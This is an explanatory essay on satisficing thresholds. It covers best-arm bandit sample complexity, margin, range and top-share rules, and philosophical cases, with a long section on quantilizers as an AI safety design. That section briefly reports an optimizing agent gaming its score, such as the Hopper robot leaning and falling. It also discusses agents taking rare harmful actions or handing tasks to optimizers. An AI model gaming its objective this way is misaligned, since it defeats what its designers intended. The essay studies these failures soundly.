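The simplest procedure tries every arm equally often and picks the one with the highest average. It goes wrong only if the best arm looks worse than it is by at least ε/2, or if some arm outside the margin looks better than it is by at least ε/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of either error for a single arm at no more than e^(−ε²t/2) after t tries. There are at most n such errors to worry about, one per arm, so each may have a chance of δ/n. Solving for t gives

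t = (2/ε²) × ln(n/δ) tries per arm,

which is the figure in Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*. The table below applies it to the ten-option menu, with the values divided by 100 so that a margin of 30 becomes 0.3.

| Arms n | Margin ε | Failure chance δ | Tries per arm | Total tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 118 | 1,180 |
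| 10 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 169 | 1,690 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,060 | 10,600 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 169 | 16,900 |

Cutting the failure chance δ to a tenth adds only 43% to the total number of tries. Cutting the margin to a third multiplies the total by nine, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. Somebody who can't make that many tries should usually widen the margin before accepting a larger δ.

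#### Why the cost grows with the number of options

Part of the growth in the simple procedure comes from the ln(n/δ) term, which Even-Dar and colleagues showed how to avoid. Their procedure, median elimination, works in rounds. In each round the agent tries all the remaining arms and drops the half with the lower averages. The best arm doesn't have to come out on top, or even survive, as long as some arm nearly as good does. The first round may lose up to ε/4 of value and each later round three quarters as much as the one before, so the losses never add up to more than ε. The later rounds need more tries per arm but have half as many arms, and the total comes to the order of

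(n/ε²) × log(1/δ).

*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proved that no procedure can remove the remaining factor n in the worst case. In the proof, one coin is slightly biased towards heads and all the others appear to be fair. Any of the others might actually be better than the biased coin by more than the allowed margin. An agent that has tried such a coin only a few times can't tell, and would fail too often if that coin were the best. Each coin therefore needs on the order of (1/ε²) × log(1/δ) tries. Even coins inside the margin need them, because the agent has to make sure that none of these acceptable choices is actually much better than the rest.

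"Of the order of" leaves out constants that can be very large. Hassidim and colleagues calculated that with 100 arms median elimination needs more than 1,000 times (n/ε²) × ln(1/δ) tries. For ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, that is over 3.3 million, compared with 16,900 for the simple procedure. The simple procedure needs fewer tries for any menu of fewer than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ arms, which is far more than any real menu has. Their algorithm drops arms much faster at first. As the number of arms grows, the number of tries it needs approaches (n/2ε²) × ln(1/δ), provided δ is at least 1/n, and they proved that no procedure that discards arms successively can do better. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that limit is about 150 tries per arm, while the simple procedure needs 3,363 per arm on a menu of a million. Below 100,000 arms, however, their algorithm just runs the simple procedure, so most people can start with that.

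*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) still uses median elimination as a building block. Median elimination is fine for showing how the number of samples needed grows, but it would be a poor guide to how many samples to plan for.

The factor n can shrink if the agent learns about other options by trying one. Suppose a flat's value is a weighted sum of a few features, such as floor area and distance from the station. Each viewing then gives information about the weights, and so about every flat. For such problems, *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a procedure in which the number of trials depends on the number of features and on a measure of how widely the options spread, not directly on the number of options.

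#### What the margin saves

Without any margin, the agent has to separate the best arm from the runner-up, however close they are. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) settled how many tries this takes in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, with the main theorems checked in Lean. The number is roughly proportional to H × (log(1/δ) + a term that reflects how the gaps are spread over different sizes). Here an arm's gap is its distance below the best, and H is the sum of 1/gap² over all arms except the best.

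With the ten-option menu's values again divided by 100, H is about 79, and the arm worth 0.86 contributes 51 of that. If that arm were worth 0.99, it would contribute 10,000. With a margin, each arm contributes at most 1/ε² to the corresponding bound in Mannor and Tsitsiklis, which is about 11 when ε is 0.3. The margin saves the most effort on menus with near ties, because the agent no longer has to work hard to separate options that are almost equally good.

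#### Knowing the best value, or skipping the proof

If the agent knows U*, but not which arm provides it, the search takes fewer tries. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a procedure that runs median elimination with low confidence to find a candidate, tests that candidate thoroughly, and starts again if it fails. The expected number of tries is of the order of (1/ε²) × (n + log(1/δ)). Only the tests of candidates need high confidence, so n and log(1/δ) are added instead of multiplied. With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.001, n × ln(1/δ) is about 6,900 and n + ln(1/δ) is about 1,007. An unlucky run can take much longer than the average.

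If an agent knows U*, the margin rule becomes a fixed threshold of U* − ε. An upper bound on U* can be used in place of U* if it is less than ε above it, but the threshold is then stricter than necessary.

An agent can also save tries by not verifying that the arm it chooses is within the margin. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, distinguish between finding an arm within the margin and verifying that it is. Verification requires trying every arm at least once, because any untried arm might be far better than the rest. Finding one can take far fewer tries. If m of the n arms are within the margin, a random sample of about n/m arms will probably contain one of them.

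On the ten-option menu with a margin of 30, three options are acceptable, and four options drawn at random include at least one of them 83% of the time. Suppose the agent draws 5, 20, 34 and 71. The option worth 71 is acceptable, but the agent can't know that, because an unseen option might be worth 150.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested the difference on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, using the share of voters who found each caption funny as its true average. A leading verifying algorithm needed several million votes to certify a caption as within about 0.32 of the best, a very wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm settled on acceptable captions orders of magnitude sooner over a large range of margins. But it gives no signal when it has finished, so somebody has to decide when to stop on other grounds, such as a budget. Anyone reporting that an agent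 has come "within ε of the best" should therefore specify whether the agent proved this or used a method that is merely likely to achieve it.

#### Stopping when the estimates are close

Statistical estimates can also supply the upper bound. Suppose the agent keeps a range for each arm that very probably contains the true average. If the leading arm's range starts at 0.82 and no arm's range goes above 0.95, then B is 0.95. Provided all the ranges are right, the leader's average is within 0.13 of the best and at least 86% of it. The agent can check this after every try, and on an easy menu it may stop long before it reaches the worst-case number of tries.

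Even-Dar and colleagues use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The agent discards an action once its upper estimate falls below another action's lower estimate, and it stops when the upper and lower estimates for every remaining action are close together. For the whole policy to be within ε of the best, the two estimates for each action must differ by less than ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference must be less than 0.05. The margin for single actions is much tighter than the margin for the whole policy because small errors at each step add up over the life of the policy.

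### Units and zeros

A margin is in the same unit as the values, so it must be rescaled when they are. If every value on the ten-option menu is multiplied by 10, as in a switch from dollars to dimes, U* becomes 1,000. A margin of 30 then accepts only the best option, and it has to be raised to 300 to accept the same three as before. A fraction of 0.7 still accepts those three.

If 100 is added to every value instead, the options are worth 102, 105, 111, 120, 134, 147, 158, 171, 186 and 200. A margin of 30 sets the cutoff at 170 and still accepts the same three options. The fraction rule sets the cutoff at 0.7 × 200 = 140 and now accepts five. If 50 is subtracted from the original values, the best option is worth 50 and the fraction rule's cutoff is 35, so only the options originally worth 86 and 100 pass. Adding a constant k to every value lowers the fraction cutoff, measured on the original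 scale, by (1 − c) × k.

The fraction rule needs a scale with a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing that matters. Money received, lives saved and tasks completed have one, but many scores, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a reward with a constant bonus added, do not.

A guarantee stated as a ratio applies only to the quantity it was proved for. Even when that quantity has an obvious zero, the same outcome may also be measured on another scale. In the building with six junctions, the manager who put guards at all of them used twice the smallest number needed, which is within the guaranteed ratio. The same arrangement can just as correctly be measured by how many junctions it leaves free of guards. It then achieves 0% of the optimum, because it leaves none free and the best arrangement leaves three.

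#### Why utilities have no natural zero

The problem is most serious for the utilities of decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, the person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One such function assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 100 to the best. If the person considers a third outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 70.

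The 0 and the 100 were arbitrary. If the worst outcome gets 100 and the best gets 200, the same gamble gives the third outcome 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. Both scales describe the same preferences, but the third outcome has 70% of the best outcome's utility on the first scale and 85% on the second, so it fails a fraction rule with c = 0.8 on the first and passes on the second. No choice the person could make would show which scale is right, so "at least 80% of the best achievable utility" has no meaning until someone picks a zero.

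The unit of utility is also arbitrary, so a margin stated only as a number has no meaning either. This is easier to fix, because the person setting the margin can define it as the difference in utility between two familiar outcomes, such as arriving on time and arriving ten minutes late. If the scale's unit changes, the margin changes in the same proportion as every other difference in utility.

#### When every value is negative

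Suppose an agent has to choose among three repairs with values of −100, −120 and −150, the negatives of their costs. The best value, U*, is −100, so with c = 0.7 the cutoff is −70 and no repair passes. Multiplying a negative number by a fraction below 1 moves it towards zero, so the fraction rule puts the cutoff above the best value whenever U* is negative. When U* is 0, the cutoff is also 0 and only the best option passes.

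If the costs have a true zero, we can fix this by stating the rule in costs, as with the guards, and accepting any repair that costs at most 1.25 times as much as the cheapest. The repairs costing 100 and 120 are then acceptable. This doesn't work for a mixture of gains and losses, or for a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

### Measuring from somewhere other than zero

Changing the unit and the zero of a utility scale does leave one thing alone, the ratio between two differences. In the gamble example, the third outcome is 70% of the way from the worst to the best on both scales. A fraction rule can therefore be repaired by measuring from a reference point z that belongs to the problem and not to the scale. An option then passes if

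U(a) ≥ z + c × (U* − z).

If z is 0, this is the ordinary fraction rule. The two repairs that philosophers have proposed differ in what they use for z.

Bradley's version, the range rule, accepts an option if its shortfall from the best is at most a set fraction r of the gap between the best and worst options, so r is 1 − c. On the ten-option menu the gap is 98. With r = 0.3, the largest allowed shortfall is 29.4 and the cutoff is 70.6, so the rule accepts 71, 86 and 100. Adding 100 to every value raises the cutoff to 170.6, so the same options pass. The rule also works for the three repairs, where the gap is 50. With r = 0.4, the largest allowed shortfall is 20, so the rule accepts the repairs worth −100 and −120.

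Hurka's version, the share-of-improvement rule, uses the present situation, as in the earlier example with a cutoff of 76.

| Reference point z | Rule | Cutoff with c = 0.7 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on the scale | Fraction | 70 | 71, 86, 100 |
| Worst option, worth 2 | Range | 70.6 | 71, 86, 100 |
| Present situation, worth 20 | Share of improvement | 76 | 86, 100 |
| Present situation, worth 60 | Share of improvement | 88 | 100 |

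#### What the range rule needs

The range rule requires the worst option as well as the best, and agents rarely look for bad options. They can use the worst value seen so far instead. The worst option on the menu can't be better than that, so the resulting cutoff is at least as high as the true one. Suppose the agent has an upper bound of 100 and the worst option it has seen is worth 20. The cutoff is 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76, and any option that passes would also pass under the true rule. If the agent later finds the option worth 2, the cutoff falls to 70.6 and an option worth 71 becomes acceptable. Somebody who wants a more lenient cutoff can therefore lower it by adding a terrible option to the menu.

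The range rule also adjusts to the spread of values whether or not that spread matters. On a menu of two options worth 99 and 100, it rejects the option worth 99 for any r below 1. A margin of 30 or a fraction of 0.7 would accept both.

#### What the share-of-improvement rule needs

The present situation is usually easier to observe than the worst option, but it still needs a definition. For an agent halfway through a task, it could mean the current state, the state when the task began, or what would happen if the agent did nothing further. These can differ greatly if things are getting worse on their own.

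The choice matters most when the agent applies the rule repeatedly. Starting from 20 on the ten-option menu, an agent with a share of 70% needs at least 76 and might take the option worth 86. If it can choose again from the same menu, and 86 now counts as the present situation, the cutoff rises to 86 + 0.7 × 14 = 95.8 and only the option worth 100 passes. On a larger menu, each round leaves at most 30% of the remaining shortfall, so less than 3% of the original is left after three rounds. The agent ends up close to an optimizer, although each decision followed a fairly relaxed rule. Fixing the starting point at the beginning of the task prevents this.

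The rule also fails if the present situation is better than every option. If the present situation is worth 120, the largest "improvement" on the ten-option menu is −20, the cutoff is 120 − 14 = 106, and no option passes. Adding "leave things as they are" to the menu solves the problem, because U* is then never below the present value and the agent may do nothing.

Both repairs still need U* or an upper bound on it, so neither works unchanged on a menu with no best option. If the bound is loose, they become too strict, as the plain fraction rule does. For example, if the present situation is worth 20 and U* is 100, requiring 70% of the possible gain sets the threshold at 76, but using a bound of 110 raises it to 83.

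## Setting a cutoff at the top share of options

The top-share rule works without U* or an upper bound on it. Someone chooses a reference distribution over options and then the share q of it that counts as the top. The agent draws options at random from that distribution, ranks them by value, estimates the cutoff from the ranking, and accepts any option above it.

### How many options to draw

An agent that needs only one good option can skip the cutoff and take the best option it has drawn. Suppose it wants one from the top 5%. Each draw misses the top 5% with a probability of at most 0.95, so n independent draws all miss with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. For any share q, the agent keeps its chance of failure down to δ by making n large enough that

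(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

With q = 5% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so 59 draws are enough.

| Top share q | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the menu, so the best of 59 draws has a 95% chance of being in the top 5% whether there are a thousand options or a billion. On a short menu, an agent that never draws the same option twice needs fewer draws. For the top 30% of the ten-option menu, it needs six instead of nine.

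The draws must come from the reference distribution. The first 59 flats on a website that sorts by price are not a random sample, so the best of them may be far below the top 5%.

The guarantee also covers only an option's rank, and a high-ranking option may be worth very little. In a lottery where one ticket in a million wins, every losing ticket is in the top 1%, because only a millionth of the tickets are better.

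An agent that will judge many later options needs a cutoff. The best of the 59 draws would be safe but very strict, since a new option beats it only about one time in 60. With 1,000 draws, the agent can use the 50th best, and the true share of options above it will usually be within a percentage point of 5%. To be 95% sure that the share is no more than 5%, the agent should use the 39th best, which admits 3.9% of options on average.

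### When measurements are noisy

Engineers who design factories or computer networks often can't rank their candidate designs, because the simulation they use to judge each one is slow and gives a different answer every time. Ordinal optimization, a method from the early 1990s, looks for designs that are better than others without first estimating accurately how good each one is. One of its principles is that relaxing the requirement of strict optimality can make an intractable problem tractable (Ho, 1994, *Overview of ordinal optimization*).

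Ranking options takes much less data than estimating their values precisely. Suppose two designs have true averages of 60 and 80, and single runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 20. Nine runs of each design are enough to rank them correctly 98% of the time, but estimating one design's average to within 1, with 95% confidence, takes more than 1,500 runs. The chance of a wrong ranking shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, while the error in an estimate shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

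Accepting any option in the top share, instead of only the very best, makes the task easier still. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 designs once each, their true performances follow a normal distribution, and the noise in each simulation is as large as the spread in true performance. The design with the best result then has about an 80% chance of being in the true top 5%. The five designs with the best results include at least one from the top 5% more than 99% of the time, so the engineer can carefully simulate only those five. If the results were pure noise, the shortlist would be a random draw and would need nearly 90 designs to be that reliable.

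Ho also points out that similar systems can share much of the computation. For example, the engineer can run every factory layout on the same stream of simulated orders. A busy day then affects all the layouts, so less of the difference between their results is due to luck.

#### Bandits with too many arms to try

Bandit researchers have worked out how many noisy trials an agent needs to find an option in the top share. Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan (2019), in *PAC Identification of Many Good Arms in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, count an arm as acceptable if its true mean is no more than ε below the cutoff for the top share q of arms, with shares measured under the distribution from which the agent draws arms. They allow the small margin ε because an agent can't reliably tell an arm at the cutoff from one slightly below it.

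The simplest method is to draw enough arms that one of them is probably in the top share, and then look for a nearly best arm among those. Suppose q is 5%, ε is 0.1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent may fail 5% of the time, with that chance split equally between the two stages. The first stage draws 72 arms. In the second, the equal-tries procedure described earlier takes (2/0.1²) × ln(72/0.025), or about 1,594 tries per arm, for a total of about 115,000. On a menu of a million arms, the same procedure would need about 3.4 billion tries to come within 0.1 of the best arm. The two-stage method's guarantee is weaker, since an arm within 0.1 of the top-5% cutoff may be much further from U*.

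If the top share consists of the best m of n arms, the number of tries depends on n/m instead of n. *PAC Identification of a Bandit Arm Relative to a Reward Quantile* suggests drug discovery as an application, since the arms there are molecular configurations and may number in the thousands. With infinitely many arms, a top share may be the only feasible target. Gong and Sellke (2023) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* that arms within ε of the best can then be arbitrarily rare, so no procedure can guarantee finding one within a known number of tries. A top share avoids this problem because, for example, arms in the top 5% always make up at least 5% of the supply.

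The two-stage method has a flaw, which is that it "pays twice" for high confidence. A smaller δ requires more arms in the first stage and also more tries per arm in the second, so the total grows with the square of log(1/δ):

(1/qε²) × log²(1/δ).

Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan reduce this with an algorithm called P3. It runs several cheap searches, each of which may fail a quarter of the time, and then holds a careful final among the winners. For δ = 0.05 it needs 15 such searches. The total is now of the order of

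(1/ε²) × ((1/q) × log(1/δ) + log²(1/δ)).

With q = 1% and δ = 0.001, the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from about 4,770 to about 740, ignoring constants.

Gong and Sellke remove the squared term by estimating the cutoff first. Their algorithm then tries new arms one at a time, each a limited number of times, and accepts an arm if its average is well above the estimate. The expected number of tries is on the order of log(1/q) × log(1/δ) / (qε²). No algorithm can do better in the worst case, except perhaps by removing the factor log(1/q).

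The estimated cutoff can't always be close to the true one. Suppose 5.01% of the arms are worth 0.9 and the rest 0.5. The top-5% cutoff is then 0.9, but if only 4.99% of the arms were worth 0.9, it would be 0.5. An agent would have to draw more than ten million arms to tell these cases apart. Gong and Sellke therefore let the estimate fall anywhere between the cutoff for the top share q and the cutoff for half that share, give or take ε/3. Anyone who sets a top share should likewise treat q as approximate, and shouldn't make anything important depend on the difference between 5% and 4%.

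These results bound the average number of tries. An agent that must stop after exactly N tries does slightly worse. Gong and Sellke find that when δ is very small, such an agent needs a number of tries proportional to log(1/δ) × (log log(1/δ))², and q no longer affects the leading term.

### Only the ranking matters

The top-share rule accepts the same options after any change of scale that preserves their order. If we replace each value on the ten-option menu with its base-10 logarithm, the best option is worth 2 and the worst about 0.3. The top 30% still consists of the options originally worth 71, 86 and 100. A fraction rule with c = 0.7 now has a cutoff of 1.4 and accepts six options instead of three. The range rule, which is unaffected by a change of unit or zero point, also goes from three options to six. The top-share rule therefore suits ratings from 1 to 5 and other scores where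 only the order is meaningful, and it works just as well when every value is negative.

When outcomes are uncertain, this holds only if the change of scale applies to each option's expected value. Rescaling the outcomes before averaging them can change the ranking. An option that yields 60 or 100 with equal chance has an expected value of 80, so it ranks above a certain 79. If we average the logarithms of the outcomes instead, the uncertain option is only as good as a certain 77.5, so it ranks below the 79.

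#### What counts as one option

The way options are counted matters, although the scale doesn't. Suppose the option worth 100 on the ten-option menu comes in four nearly identical versions, worth 100, 99.9, 99.8 and 99.7. With equal weights, the menu now has thirteen options, and the top 30% includes only the four versions. The options worth 71 and 86 fail, although they haven't changed. Copies of a bad option have the opposite effect. If the option worth 2 comes in eleven versions, the menu has twenty options, the top 30% includes six, and an option worth 34 passes.

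The remedy is to divide the weight of the original option among its copies. Four versions with a weight of 2.5% each take up the same 10% as before, and the rule again accepts 71 and 86. This requires deciding what counts as a copy, since two flats on different floors of the same building might be two options or one.

On a continuous menu, even "equal weights" is ambiguous. Suppose a van can cover 100 km at any speed from 50 to 100 km/h, and faster is better. If all speeds have equal weight, the top 10% begins at 95 km/h. If all journey times, which range from 60 to 120 minutes, have equal weight, the top 10% includes any journey of up to 66 minutes, or a speed of at least about 91 km/h. Both are valid, so a specification that sets the cutoff at "the top 10% of journeys" should state whether speeds or times have equal weight.

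Some searches need several good options. Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan give the example of a company that needs five workers from a pool of 1,000, at least 15% of whom have the necessary skill. Any five of the best 150 will do, so testing everybody to find the best five would be a waste. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018) also studies searches for several good arms. Uneven weights cause a different problem in these searches. Suppose an agent needs two different options from the top 10%, and a single option has 9.99% of the weight. The other good options share the remaining 0.01%, so finding a second one takes 10,000 draws on average. To rule this out when k options are needed, Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan require that no option in the top share q has a weight above q/k.

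### The quantilizer

A reference distribution can also limit how far an agent departs from normal behaviour. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed this use in *Quantilizers* (2016). Taylor was concerned that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An optimizer searches for the highest score, even among actions that no person would consider.

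A quantilizer instead picks from the top share q of a reference distribution D, which might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. The procedure is:

1. Sort the actions by expected utility U, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the weights D(a), until the total reaches q.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, each with probability D(a)/q. If the last action's weight takes the total past q, count only the part that fits.

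Suppose a retail chain uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to raise its profits. Each plan's weight is how often a human manager would choose it. The quantilizer has data on the plans' profits but not their hidden costs. Profits and hidden costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Weight D | Profit U | Hidden cost | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sell customers' data | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
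| Open a new branch | 4.9% | 60 | 10 | 49% |
| Extend opening hours | 10% | 50 | 5 | 50% |
| Advertise | 35% | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 50% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

An optimizer would sell the data and leave the company 1,000 worse off. The manager's choices bring in 29.4 on average at a hidden cost of 3.7, for a net gain of 25.8. The quantilizer's bring in 64.4 at a hidden cost of 27.4, for a net gain of 37. It still sells the data 1% of the time, ten times as often as the manager would. If the hidden cost of selling the data were above 3,250, copying the manager would be better.

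#### The limit on hidden costs

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. The proof is short. Step 3 never gives an action a probability above D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which may be anything from zero up, and let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking it. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

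In the example, the limit on the average cost is 10 × 3.69 = 36.9, and the actual average is 27.4. Relying on this limit requires knowing that hidden costs are small on average when people choose, but not which actions have them. A single unlucky choice can still cost 2,000, because the limit applies only to the average.

Among strategies that guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of D, a quantilizer also achieves the highest expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) restates this theorem with a proof, which runs roughly as follows. Any strategy raises some action's probability the most compared with D, say by a factor of t. In the worst case, all the hidden cost belongs to that action, and the strategy's expected cost is t times that of D. To guarantee a factor of at most 1/q, a strategy must therefore keep every action's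 probability at or below D(a)/q. A strategy gets the most utility within those limits by giving the best action as much probability as it is allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

For the optimizer in the example, t is 1,000, because it always does something that the manager does one time in a thousand. For an action that never occurs under D, there is no limit. Carey observes that on a continuous menu, each individual action has probability zero under D. An agent that settles on one action therefore has no guarantee, even if it chose that action by balancing utility against similarity to human behaviour.

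The theorem assumes that nobody knows where the hidden costs are. Someone who expects them among the very highest-scoring actions can do better by also cutting off the top of the ranking. In the example, leaving out the top 0.1% removes the plan to sell the data.

#### Choosing q

If the company can estimate the average hidden cost of its managers' choices, it can pick the q with the best guaranteed result. That result is the quantilizer's expected profit minus the largest hidden cost the theorem allows.

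| q | Expected profit | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the manager) | 29.4 | 3.7 | 25.8 |
| 0.5 | 38.9 | 7.4 | 31.5 |
| 0.15 | 59.6 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 | 36.9 | 27.5 |
| 0.05 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 154.0 | 369.0 | −215.0 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.15, where the quantilizer chooses only among the top three plans. As q falls below that, the possible cost grows faster than the profit. If people's choices have any hidden cost, a small enough q makes the guarantee worthless.

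#### Hidden benefits

The limit depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never good. Carey shows that if an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, and the hidden effects of people's choices average a loss of at most k, a quantilizer's guarantee falls from U − k/q to U − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q, where U is its expected utility. For q = 0.1, the extra term is 9b. The guarantee is weaker because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. If 90% of people's choices have a hidden benefit of b and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9b, the average is zero, but the quantilizer may pick only from the harmful 10%.

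If hidden costs have a known maximum but hidden benefits don't, either an optimizer or a plain imitator has a better guarantee than any quantilizer with q between 0 and 1. If neither has a maximum, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot called Hopper was supposed to move forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned forward, so an optimizer learned to lean and fall over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring share of human demonstrations.

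Quantilizers did better than the optimizer on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey suggests that errors in learning from limited demonstrations may undermine the guarantees. There were 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper and only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% in pinball would be about four games.

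### Objections to quantilizers

*Quantilization*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sampling is not the main difficulty, because an agent can draw from D until an option passes the estimated cutoff, which takes about 1/q draws. A related method, taking the best of n draws, is already common with language models.

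#### Where the reference distribution comes from

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on D. If D comes from a model that predicts very accurately what a given person will do in a given situation, D may put almost all its weight on one action, which the quantilizer then takes. A possible fix is to vary the situation slightly, for example by changing the order in which the person sees the options, and to collect the predicted choices. This gives a range of things the person could easily have done. It seems reasonable when people overlook good plans by accident, but less so when they avoid a plan for a reason that the variation removes.

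Giving equal weight to everything the agent could do is simple, but it removes the connection to human behaviour that the safety argument depends on. Some results on power-seeking then apply to quantilizers as well as to optimizers.

Even a good model of people includes the disastrous actions they occasionally take. If people take one such action once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may take it once in a thousand, so q has to be set according to how bad the disaster would be. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in D tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

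#### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q applies to each choice. If the harm from each choice is separate, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times what it would be under D. But some harms need a series of steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and a person would take each of them with a probability of 10%. The person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts on average. If each step makes up the top 10% of options at its turn, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will complete the plan every time.

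The usual reply is to apply the rule once, to whole plans or policies. The probability of the harmful plan is then at most one in a billion, but the agent can improve much less on human behaviour. To get the same overall factor of ten by choosing step by step, it would need a q of 0.79 at each of the ten steps, so it could avoid only about the worst fifth of what people do. Over 100 steps, it would need a q of 0.98.

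Another proposal is to let the agent quantilize over short periods, with a person evaluating the results at the end of each. The agent then aims only for a good evaluation in the current period, so it has less reason to work towards a distant goal. The guarantees are still much weaker than those for quantilizing over whole plans.

#### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to an optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. In a numbered list of random draws from D, on average one entry in every 1/q is in the top share q, so a list a few times as long as 1/q almost certainly contains one. Giving that entry's number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few more, so an optimizer that can output only this many bits can do about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if D favours options with short descriptions,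 so that an option described in n bits has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as an optimizer limited to n bits.

The limit is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and was generally dissatisfied with that approach.

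The two agents' equivalence in how well they score on U does not necessarily extend to hidden costs, which are the reason for using a quantilizer. Those costs depend on what is on the list. If the entries are draws from human behaviour, an optimizer that picks the best of n entries takes any given action at most n times as often as people do, so it has the same kind of limit as a quantilizer. If the list contains every short program, the number of bits offers little protection.

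The argument does show that a small q is dangerous if D gives a non-negligible probability to handing the task over to an optimizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if it is bizarre under D, but the smaller q is, the more improbable it has to be. If people would do it once in 100,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 10,000, but one with q = 0.00001 could do it every time.

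## Checking a rule by the choices it permits

One can check a threshold by taking a single menu of options, listing those that pass, and asking whether each would be an acceptable choice. Moral philosophers have tested satisficing this way since the 1980s. They usually assume that the agent knows every option and its outcome, so ignorance can't excuse a poor choice.

Most defenders of satisficing in ethics adopted it because maximizing seems to ask too much. As Turri explains, if a person could do the most good by giving nearly everything to charity, a maximizing theory makes it wrong to give less. With a lower threshold, giving $100 might be enough. A lower threshold would also leave room for acts that go beyond duty, such as giving away half of one's income when 5% would do.

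### Pleasure, pain and talent

Hurka compares the rules using three cases. In the first, you aren't hungry after a good lunch, but you would enjoy a chocolate bar, and there are free ones close by. A maximizer has to say that you act wrongly if you don't get one. Hurka finds this implausible, and thinks a bystander has no duty to fetch you one either. In the second, a person is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything. A comparative rule lets you stop after relieving a reasonable percentage, which Hurka finds unacceptable.

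Suppose we measure well-being on a scale where 50 is reasonable contentment. You are at 70 after lunch, and the chocolate would take you to 72. The person in pain is at 0, and you could bring them to 60. A fixed level of 50 lets you skip the chocolate and requires you to bring the other person to at least 50. A rule that requires 70% of the possible improvement is stricter than the fixed level when little is at stake and more lenient when a lot is. It makes skipping the chocolate wrong, since that achieves 0% of the improvement, but lets you leave the other person at 42.

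A margin of 5 gives better results. You may skip the chocolate, because 70 is within 5 of 72, and you must bring the person in pain to at least 55. Hurka's cases are therefore stronger evidence against percentages than against small margins. The fixed level also lets you stop at 50 when reaching 60 would take no extra effort, but Hurka accepts this because he thinks we must make sure people are reasonably happy, not ecstatic.

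The third case counts against the fixed level. Someone with the talent of a Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary standard of achievement with little effort, and would then have no duty to develop that talent further. If the standard were high enough that even a Bach had to work for it, most people would never reach it. A comparative rule does better here, since it always requires some share of what the person could achieve, but Hurka prefers maximizing.

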